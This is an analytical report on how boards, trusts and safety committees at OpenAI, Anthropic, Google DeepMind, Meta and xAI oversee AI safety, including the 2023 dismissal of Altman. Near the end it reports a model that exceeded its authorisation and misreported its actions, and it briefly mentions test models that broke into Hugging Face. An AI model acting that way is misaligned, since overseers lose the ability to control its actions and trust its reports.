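Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that boards already risk liability if their companies deploy systems that can repeatedly improve themselves with little human control. The case for liability is strongest when directors have heard that a design choice would make a system impossible to monitor and have approved it without demanding safeguards. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so part of the board's job is now to see that the company obeys the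 law.

No court has accepted this argument yet. *Marchand* and the Boeing case both concerned physical danger in industries with established safety rules. After hackers used a SolarWinds software update to break into customers' systems, stockholders sued the company's directors for poor oversight of cybersecurity. The courts dismissed the claim because the stockholders had not shown bad faith. Stanford Law School concludes that a company's lawyers should present AI safety to the board as a matter of legal compliance, since Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor a purely commercial risk.

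A developer would find it hard to deny that safety is mission critical after publishing a document about models that might help kill thousands of people. But OpenAI's board has a safety committee and receives briefings on major releases, which is probably enough to defeat a claim that it never tried to stay informed. A lawsuit would more likely depend on how the directors responded to a particular warning, such as a report that a model had attacked another company's systems. Even then, the business judgment rule might protect directors who had studied the warning in good faith.

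### When the injured are not stockholders

The oversight claim against Boeing's directors belonged to Boeing, so the families of the people who died could not have brought it, and the settlement compensated the company for its own losses. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion in a separate 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice over a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. That included $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families and other beneficiaries.

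People harmed by an AI model would likewise have to sue the developer under ordinary injury law or hope that a prosecutor or regulator acted. They might struggle to prove that the model caused the harm. Investigators could recover flight data from a crashed plane, but the victims of a biological attack would have to show that the attacker had used a particular model and could not have carried out the attack without it. The damage might also exceed the developer's total assets.

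Stockholders can't be relied on to enforce safety through oversight suits, because they can recover only what the company lost. If a dangerous release injured people outside the company and the developer kept its profits, stockholders would have no loss to recover. The threat of an oversight suit is therefore weakest when a company can leave other people to bear the losses from an accident.

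## What AI developers' charters and policies let overseers do

Because lawsuits put little pressure on directors over safety, overseers depend heavily on the powers the company has given them in writing, and some of those powers are easier to take away than others. A charter changes only when the board proposes an amendment and stockholders approve it. A promise to a state attorney general is also hard to drop quietly, because a public official can enforce it. A safety policy is much easier to change, because the company can rewrite it itself. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and by August OpenAI was rewriting its own.

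### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. When OpenAI turned that company into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26% of the shares. The Foundation controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove its directors. OpenAI wanted a more conventional share structure to raise the very large sums that training requires. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the change and doubted that the Foundation would control the company in practice.

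The doubt is reasonable because, at first, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. Directors who have approved a plan on the company's board are unlikely to reject it when they meet again as the Foundation's board.

Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which was very different when OpenAI set it up in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Its members were four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five senior technical staff who worked under him, so management held six of the nine places. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safety processes, so Altman was helping to review his own company's conduct.

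In September 2024, after that review, Altman and the staff members left OpenAI's committee and Kolter became chair. The committee also gained the authority, together with the full board, to delay a release over safety concerns.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had to satisfy those of Delaware, where the non-profit is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted a set of conditions. Several of them concern oversight of safety:

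- On questions of safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the company's mission. They may not weigh the stockholders' financial interests.
- The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require safeguards, up to and including a halt to a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The chair of the SSC may not be a director of OpenAI Group, but may attend its board meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly receive.
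- Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including that chair, who did not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The first condition is much stricter than the balancing duty in public benefit corporation law, but somebody first has to decide that a question is about safety. If the company launches two weeks early to beat a competitor, the sales team will call that a commercial decision, while the people who lose two weeks of testing may disagree. The condition protects the public only if the directors hear about the lost testing time.

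The second condition lets the committee act without first proving that a model crossed the threshold for "High" capability. This addresses a weakness of any policy built on thresholds, because a model that scores just below the threshold may still be dangerous.

The committee has strong formal authority, but its power in practice depends on what it knows, and it still learns most of that from briefings by company leadership. Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings gives him a second source of information, and probably early warning of plans that have not reached the committee. Attending does not let him check whether a test was sound, however, because the company's directors depend on the same executives and reports.

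The Safety Advisory Group can only advise, but everyone above it relies on its reading of the test results. If the group recommends a release, then to block it the SSC would have to find a danger that the company's specialists had missed or dismissed. If the group objects and the chief executive overrules it, the SSC already has a case against the release. The SSC would therefore benefit greatly from a firm rule that it must receive every such objection in writing before launch.

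### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has completed its share offering. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October and later amended, divides the common stock into five classes:

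- Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each.
- Class N shares belong mainly to strategic business partners and normally carry no votes.
- A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of some directors. It belongs to the Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's founders.
- A single Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and elects the other directors, who make up a majority of the board.
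- Class E shares go to employees other than the founders and carry votes on a few limited matters.

Only the Class A and Class N shares give their holders a claim on the company's profits.

The founders keep 50.1% of the vote however many shares Anthropic sells, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside the Founder LLC and the majority decides, so any four can direct the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The trust would keep its Class T share.

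Anthropic's case for this structure is close to stewardship theory. In a draft of the filing, described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, it told investors that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warned that the founders might make decisions that hurt the share price. Critics object that public shareholders will have little say over the company's direction (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

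Public shareholders' weakness may help safety, because many of them would press for faster releases. But the votes that leave them weak also protect the founders from anyone who thinks the founders are moving too fast. Apart from the founders themselves, only the trust and the directors it elects can restrain them, so the exact number of directors the trust can elect matters.

### The seventh director

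Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Straits Times reported in September that Class A and Class F holders would elect three directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and a third person whom Anthropic had not yet named. The trust would elect the other four. The Tech Portal gave the same numbers in November. If no other rules applied, the trust could choose a majority of the board without anyone else's approval.

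According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects only three directors by itself. It nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

Head Topics is an aggregator that used AI to help rewrite a CTV News story, so this is weaker evidence than the filing itself, but it fits the other evidence. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, which leaves room for an exception. Financial Express reports that Anthropic expects to use an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder, which would allow directors who aren't independent to serve on its nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, says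 Daniela Amodei is on that committee.

The trust therefore probably cannot form a board majority without the founders' consent. The founders cannot choose the seventh director alone either, because only the trust can nominate one, so the seat will probably go to someone both sides accept. That may be a sensible way to choose a tie-breaker, but it gives the trust firm control of only three of the seven seats.

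If the three directors whom the trust alone elects want to stop a release and the three whom the shareholders elect want to go ahead, the holder of the seventh seat decides. If that seat is empty, the board splits three to three. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), describes the charter as it stood before the offering, when the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. If that rule survived the offering, an empty seat favours the chief executive, Dario Amodei, in any dispute over a release. He presumably could not break a tie over his own dismissal, but he would not need to, because a tied motion normally fails.

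Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's seats in May 2026, before the offering, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. During those months the trust had the formal right to elect four of seven directors but had elected only three of the six in office, so the vacancy alone left it without a majority, even without a consent rule.

The offering also seems to have moved a board seat from investors to founders. Before the offering, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director of their own. Shareholders now fill the third shareholder seat by general vote, and the founders hold 50.1% of that vote.

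### What the trustees can do

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it argued that ordinary company law makes directors answer only to stockholders, even though AI may greatly harm or benefit the general public, who cannot negotiate terms with the company as customers and suppliers can. Under the trust, directors also answer to trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of everyday business and focus on extreme risks, for example by making sure that leaders had reason to test models carefully rather than to be first to market.

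The trustees do not manage the company. The prospectus denies them any authority over daily operations or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They cannot dismiss the chief executive either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Trustees who wanted to stop a dangerous release would have to work through the board:

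1. They would have to learn of the danger in time.
2. They would try to persuade the directors whom the trust elected, and could replace three of them if persuasion failed.
3. Those directors would need at least one more vote for a majority.
4. The board would then order the chief executive to hold the model back, or dismiss him.

The trustees' power to replace directors is better suited to a long disagreement than to a launch next week, because doing so takes time and new directors need more time to understand the problem. Its main effect may be to give directors a reason to take the trustees' worries seriously, even if the trustees never use it.

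The first step in the trustees' oversight, finding out about a decision, is probably the weakest. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees' right to advance notice of certain important actions. Examples are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares, neither of which includes a routine release. Trustees also advise leadership on major decisions, especially those about the risks of AI, but only on what leaders bring to them. Their role resembles the separate advisory board that Adams and Ferreira considered, except that the trustees can also replace three of the directors, which may make the chief executive less frank with them.

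Expertise could make up for some of the information the trustees lack. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. The fifth seat was vacant. None of them is a career AI safety researcher, whereas the first group of trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. The current trustees may be better at judging institutions and people, but they would need help to challenge a technical claim about a model.

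Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have elected their successors to one-year terms, so leadership does not formally decide who serves.

Stockholders may be able to override the trust. Anthropic called its design an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. It reasoned that a new structure might contain mistakes and should be possible to repair. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained seats.

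That explanation dates from before the founders had their special Class F share, and it does not settle whether the share would count. If the threshold were 85% (an invented figure) and the share counted in full, the founders would start with 50.1% of the votes and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the other votes, to change the trust. Nobody could change it against their wishes, and they would need far fewer allies than any other group.

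*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the concern that the trust agreement could leave the trustees without practical power, even if nobody intended that. In the charter, loops found no way to override the trust and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by Head Topics, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point.

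### Anthropic's safety committee and scaling officer

KSL also reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. One of its members is Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust had appointed him to the board. He has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows an industry in which regulators can keep a product off the market. It is hard to tell much about the committee's powers from its name, and Anthropic has made no public promise about the committee comparable to what OpenAI told the attorneys general about the SSC.

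Below the board, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main document on catastrophic risk. Under the versions in force in 2024 and 2025, the officer and the chief executive together approved decisions to train or release models. The officer also received reports that staff had broken the policy and had to tell the board about serious breaches.

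Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is one named person with a duty to say yes or no, which OpenAI's advisory group does not have. But the officer is not independent of leadership. Sam McCandlish held the post first and Jared Kaplan took over in 2024, and both are founders who vote in the Founder LLC. A founder is hard to intimidate and hard for the chief executive to sideline, but would be judging the results of a strategy they helped to choose. In the three lines model, this job belongs to the second line, and the board would still need someone else to check the officer's work.

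### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers belong to much larger companies, whose boards also oversee advertising, social networks or rockets. Their published safety policies mostly describe what managers do.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework require a "safety case", a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability. Google makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body has accepted that argument. The bodies it has named for such work include an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council, both made up of employees. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of DeepMind's parent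 company, Alphabet, hold slightly more than half of its shareholder votes and can therefore decide who sits on its board.

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and board chair, and controls about 60% of shareholder votes. The directors may have the formal authority to dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Zuckerberg told employees in 2019 that without his voting control he would have lost his job several times. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, specialists assess a model's risks, and a leadership team then approves the release, orders more safeguards or asks for more tests.

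A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Meta to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and only a supermajority of the directors could remove the committee's members. A regulator can evidently make a founder-controlled company accept an overseer whom the founder cannot dismiss at will. Meta has not voluntarily adopted the same protection for AI safety.

SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, acquired xAI in February 2026. The Straits Times, comparing SpaceX's June share offering with Anthropic's, notes that it concentrated power in Musk's hands. xAI's risk policy of August 2025 assigned responsibility for particular risks to named "risk owners" among its staff. xAI has not said publicly what role the SpaceX board plays in its model releases. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by 2024, so its directors lost the weak duty it carries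 to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests.

Law professors Fan and Nguyen argue in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that the law should require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. Such a rule would help most if it also specified the committee's powers, since a company could otherwise comply by creating a committee that only holds discussions.

### The five powers compared

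The table covers powers over AI safety that the companies have publicly described. Every board also has general legal authority over its company, including the right to replace the chief executive.

| | Information | Advice | Blocking a release | Pay and budgets | Appointing and dismissing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Leadership briefs the SSC; its chair also gets what company directors get | Safety Advisory Group advises leadership | SSC can halt a release | Leadership funds safeguards; SSC's role undisclosed | Foundation appoints and removes company directors; leadership appoints the advisory group |
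| **Anthropic** | Trust gets notice of some major actions | Trustees advise leadership | Board can; a veto for its safety committee is undisclosed | Independent directors handle executive pay; control of the safety budget undisclosed | Trust elects three directors alone, and probably a fourth only with consent |
| **Google DeepMind** | Internal councils review risks; what reaches Alphabet's board is undisclosed | Internal councils | Internal body must accept the safety case; board's role undisclosed | Control of the safety budget undisclosed | Page and Brin can decide board elections; selection of council members undisclosed |
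| **Meta** | What reaches the board is undisclosed | Specialists advise a leadership team | Leadership team can; board's role undisclosed | Control of the safety budget undisclosed | Zuckerberg can decide board elections |
| **xAI** | What reaches the SpaceX board is undisclosed | Role of outside advisers undisclosed | Board's role undisclosed | Control of the safety budget undisclosed | Musk dominates SpaceX; selection of risk owners undisclosed |

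The largest gap in these policies concerns budgets. None of the five developers has publicly given an overseer outside management the right to protect the safety team's money or computing power, so an executive could weaken the safety tests by cutting either one, without overruling anyone. Only OpenAI has promised a government body that a committee excluding the chief executive can halt a release.

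### Who may call a pause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is strictest at its highest level of danger, "Critical", where the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The chief executive makes the decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse it. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

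The strongest committee power the attorneys general named is halting a release. They were less explicit about halting training or internal tests. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so a committee that waited for a launch decision would have acted too late to prevent the break-in.

Under Google DeepMind's and Meta's published policies, only managers can hold back a model. Meta's 2025 framework calls for development to stop if a model reaches the framework's highest risk level and the company cannot reduce the risk. xAI wrote in its policy that it would temporarily shut down a system if continuing to run it would make a catastrophe materially more likely, but it did not give that decision to anyone outside management.

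Under earlier versions of its scaling policy, Anthropic had the simplest rule, which was to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model met the standard, and informed the board and the trust. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy relies instead on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

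Kaplan told *TIME* that it would not help anyone for one company to stop while its competitors raced ahead. The argument has some force, since a cautious company that stops may leave AI development to careless ones. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worried in the same article that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever triggering an alarm.

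Anthropic's rewrite of its rule on pausing also affects oversight. Under the old rule, a director could ask whether the safeguards were ready, and an auditor could check the answer. Under the new one, a director must also judge how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic is, which the executives know far more about than any part-time director. This gives the executives more authority over a pause in practice, although nobody's formal powers have changed.

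Amodei made a broader promise when the shares began trading. He said Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Directors and trustees can quote those words to him, and breaking a public promise would be embarrassing. But he did not give anyone else the right to decide when Anthropic has waited long enough.

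## Cases of boards confronting executives and release decisions

A board's written powers are hard to judge until the board uses them against an executive who resists. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, and he returned five days later. Much of what the public knows about those days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman of betraying its non-profit mission. In spring 2026, jurors heard sworn evidence from several of the people involved. They were not asked to decide whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman, so his lawyers had a strong incentive to bring out evidence that made Altman look dishonest.

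### What the directors knew

OpenAI's non-profit board had six members in 2023, and half of them worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so the outside directors needed Brockman or Sutskever to vote with them.

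Toner has said that Altman spent years withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright. Her best-known example is that the directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Fortune, 2024). She repeated this under oath, according to the Daily Journal. She was not surprised at the time, because she was used to the board not knowing much (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). OpenAI's staff had expected ChatGPT to be a minor research preview, so leadership may not have thought it worth briefing the board.

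A board that learns about a product from social media can require written notice of every later launch. If the chief executive then ignored the rule, the directors would have a ground for dismissal that anyone could check. When OpenAI's directors acted a year after ChatGPT's launch, they had no single breach of that kind to cite. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote Toner as explaining that there was "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. A pattern can be a good reason to distrust someone, but it is hard to explain to employees in a short announcement.

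Most of the detail came from two executives. Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever approached her with his concerns. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that the outside directors then asked him for evidence, and that he wrote them a 52-page memo. It accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever sent it only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions.

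Sutskever got most or all of the memo's screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). But she also said her concerns were entirely about management (Field, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, 2026).

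Sutskever had checked little of this material. He had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences the memo described, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. He fully believed what Murati told him. The memo suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he could not recall any discussion of this. The outside directors did talk to Murati themselves, and they may have made other inquiries he did not know about.

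Murati claimed Altman had told her that a model called GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models internally before release (Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* summarises the claim). She asked the company's lawyer, Jason Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's, and she sent the model for review as a precaution. Sutskever included the episode in his memo, but two years later he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it.

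The directors could have settled part of this quickly by asking for the review body's records and questioning Kwon. If Murati was right, they would have had a documented case of a chief executive giving false information about a safety procedure, which is far stronger than a complaint about his character. If she had misunderstood, they would have known how cautiously to read the rest of the memo.

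### Why the warnings took so long

Murati had put many of her complaints in writing by 30 September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal. She apparently shared the document, which Field describes, with Altman. She wrote that constant panic about projects and people was causing chaos, and that Altman cared about reaching $100 million in revenue but not how the company got there. She also asked him to bring concerns directly to her. A board that regularly interviewed senior executives without the chief executive present might have heard these complaints in 2022.

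Sutskever, a board member, had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He said he waited because removing him was not feasible until a majority of the directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. That changed after several directors left in 2023.

His account suggests a drawback of friendly boards that is missing from Adams and Ferreira's model. In their model, a chief executive tells a friendly board more because it is less likely to interfere. But a subordinate with bad news about the chief executive has reason to tell a friendly board less, since the directors may protect their friend and tell him who complained. A friendly board could therefore receive better information about the company's projects but worse information about the chief executive.

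### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for her Georgetown research centre on how governments and companies can make their promises believable. *Decoding Intentions* contrasted Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude model with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, which it argued had pushed competitors to cut corners. The following month, the *New York Times* reported that Altman had reprimanded Toner, arguing that the paper could damage OpenAI.

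Toner said in 2024 that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. By her account, the outside directors were already seriously discussing firing him, so the quarrel confirmed their existing distrust. Sutskever, who soon voted with her to fire Altman, also thought the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write. At one point he told Altman that he supported asking her to leave the board.

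Both sides had a reasonable point. An overseer who may never criticise the company in public loses an important way to apply pressure, and a researcher cannot easily write about AI policy without mentioning OpenAI. But executives may tell a director less if they expect to read about themselves later, and praise for a competitor makes a director's motives easier to question. OpenAI could have avoided much of this dispute by agreeing on a rule, when the director joined, about which topics required advance notice to the other directors. Any such rule should let the director publish over the chief executive's objection, because otherwise executives could veto what their overseers publish.

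Because the board was so small, the dispute over Toner's article was also a dispute over who controlled the company. If Toner had left, the remaining directors could still have dismissed Altman by three votes to two, but only with Sutskever, McCauley and D'Angelo all in agreement. Altman could also have tried to fill the empty seat with an ally.

### Five days in November

| Date | The board | Altman, staff and Microsoft |
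|---|---|---|
| **16 November** | Four directors sign a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive | Altman does not know |
| **17 November** | The directors announce that Altman was "not consistently candid" with them | Brockman, whom the board has also removed as a director, quits |
| **18 November** | The directors discuss a merger with Anthropic, according to Sutskever | Talks about Altman's return begin |
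| **19 November** | The board defends its decision in a second statement, then replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider | Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reject a compromise that D'Angelo is exploring |
| **20 November** | Sutskever changes sides | Employees threaten to leave for Microsoft in a letter that more than 750 of them eventually sign |
| **22 November** | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley give up their seats, and D'Angelo stays | Altman returns |

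The directors told outsiders very little about why they had dismissed Altman. In their Sunday statement, they said that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they gave no examples. Examples might have exposed Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied many of them. Altman testified that the board told him only that he had been less than forthcoming, and he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" (Quartz, 2026).

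Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had to guess why the board had fired Altman. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that Sunday morning that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces the message. Nadella testified in 2026 that he had never received a clear reason and that jealousy on the board may have played a part. Both executives apparently saw the dispute as a personal conflict, and the directors, who saw a failure of oversight, had given them little reason to think otherwise.

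Murati could have explained the decision to the staff better than anyone. By Monday morning she was texting Altman that the directors had explained all their reasons to her. But she had told the board she did not want to stay on as interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati's own support would have made it legitimate. Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner testified, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati was instead the first to sign the employees' letter.

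The letter is weaker evidence of confidence in Altman than the number of signatures suggests, because a person could believe every allegation against him and still have reasons to sign. Sutskever signed because he feared that the company would otherwise fall apart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Some employees also had money at stake.

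The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff stay. Nadella had offered to hire all of them to work under Altman, so OpenAI's researchers could leave together and continue much the same work. As an invented example, suppose the directors valued OpenAI's contribution to its mission at 100 if the staff stayed under a candid chief executive, 60 under Altman, and 10 if most of the staff left. Dismissal would then be the better choice only if p, the chance of keeping the staff, was above about 56%, the point at which 100p + 10(1 − p) exceeds 60.

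A director who thinks that OpenAI under Altman would be worse than no OpenAI would weigh the decision differently. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that letting it be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of a non-profit's duty to the public, since an organisation founded to make AI safe could in principle do more good by closing. Sutskever accepted that this could be true in extreme circumstances, but he did not think they had arisen. To employees, however, Toner's position meant that a director was willing to let their company fail without having told them what Altman had done wrong.

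The merger talks with Anthropic added to the mistrust. Sutskever said he did not know which side had made the first approach, that Toner seemed the most supportive director, and that practical obstacles ended the idea almost at once. This is only one account, but exploring a merger with a competitor the day after dismissing the chief executive suggests that the directors had no settled plan for running the company without him.

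### The law firm's review

After Altman's return, the new board asked two of its members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024.

According to that summary, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the previous board had broken down. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The lawyers did not trace the decision to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and restored his seat.

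OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot see which allegations the lawyers confirmed. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, which gave them a reason to want the matter closed. Musk, an opponent of Altman, alleges in his complaint that the new directors were compliant allies whom Altman had picked and Microsoft had approved (HackerNoon reproduces the text). Sutskever, who had more reason than most to doubt the review, said he knew of nothing that called the two directors' independence into question, but he felt too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

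The finding about product safety does not show that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety, though people have used it to argue that. The directors complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them, and a board with that problem cannot oversee safety either, even when no dangerous product is in dispute. Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo, if accurate, is an example of how unreliable information from an executive can affect safety oversight.

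Altman denies that he was dishonest. Asked under cross-examination, "Are you completely trustworthy?", he said, "I believe so", and acknowledged that people he had done business with had called him a liar, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Taylor, who became chair, testified that Altman had done a great job.

### Three readings of the failure

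On one reading, the directors started monitoring too late. Murati's document, the ChatGPT launch and Sutskever's private doubts all date from 2022, and by the time the board acted, it saw dismissal as the only remedy. A board that shares this view should hold regular private interviews with executives, set written rules about what the chief executive must report, and use smaller sanctions first, such as a formal warning or an independent chair. But the friendlier board of 2022 might not have used any of these measures, because its members would have needed to want the information.

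Other people think OpenAI's board had legal authority but no allies. It had what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the right to decide, while Altman, the staff and Microsoft controlled what would happen next. On this view, a board would need a successor who has agreed to defend the decision in public, evidence it can show employees on the first day, and a plan for keeping computing power and money if an investor objects. These preparations require telling more people in advance, which makes it more likely that the executive finds out. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would defeat any effort he heard about. Consulting the main investor is especially awkward, because a company with billions of dollars at stake would then have a say in a decision the non-profit was supposed to make without regard to profit.

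OpenAI's directors may have been wrong about Altman, or right about him and wrong about how to proceed. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. A board worried about such errors should commission an independent inquiry and let the executive answer the allegations before it dismisses anyone. But an inquiry takes weeks, during which a chief executive can rally investors and try to replace a director. Putting the executive on leave during the inquiry would reduce that risk, though OpenAI's staff might have revolted over a suspension too.

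The board's lack of allies best explains why Altman came back. The directors' alleged mistakes would have mattered less if the staff had been willing to work for someone else. The board had so few allies partly because it started late, so nobody outside a small group had seen a warning or a lesser sanction first. Neither the testimony nor WilmerHale's published findings settle whether Altman deserved dismissal. His return does not show that the board was wrong about him, and the staff's letter was not a judgement on the evidence, since few of the people who signed it had seen any.

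### Who made the decisions of 2026

OpenAI's board had changed a great deal by 2026, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could now halt a release. The committee had several reasons to use its powers that year, but management made the best-documented decisions.

The clearest case is OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission and failed to disclose its actions accurately. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, but Jain said that a model that persists when a task gets difficult is also more likely to exceed its instructions.

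Neither Mint nor CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentions the SSC or either of OpenAI's boards in connection with this decision. The committee may have asked for the delay, approved it or heard about it afterwards. According to the published explanation, a safety team found a problem and the company acted on it, which is how the second line in the three lines model should work.

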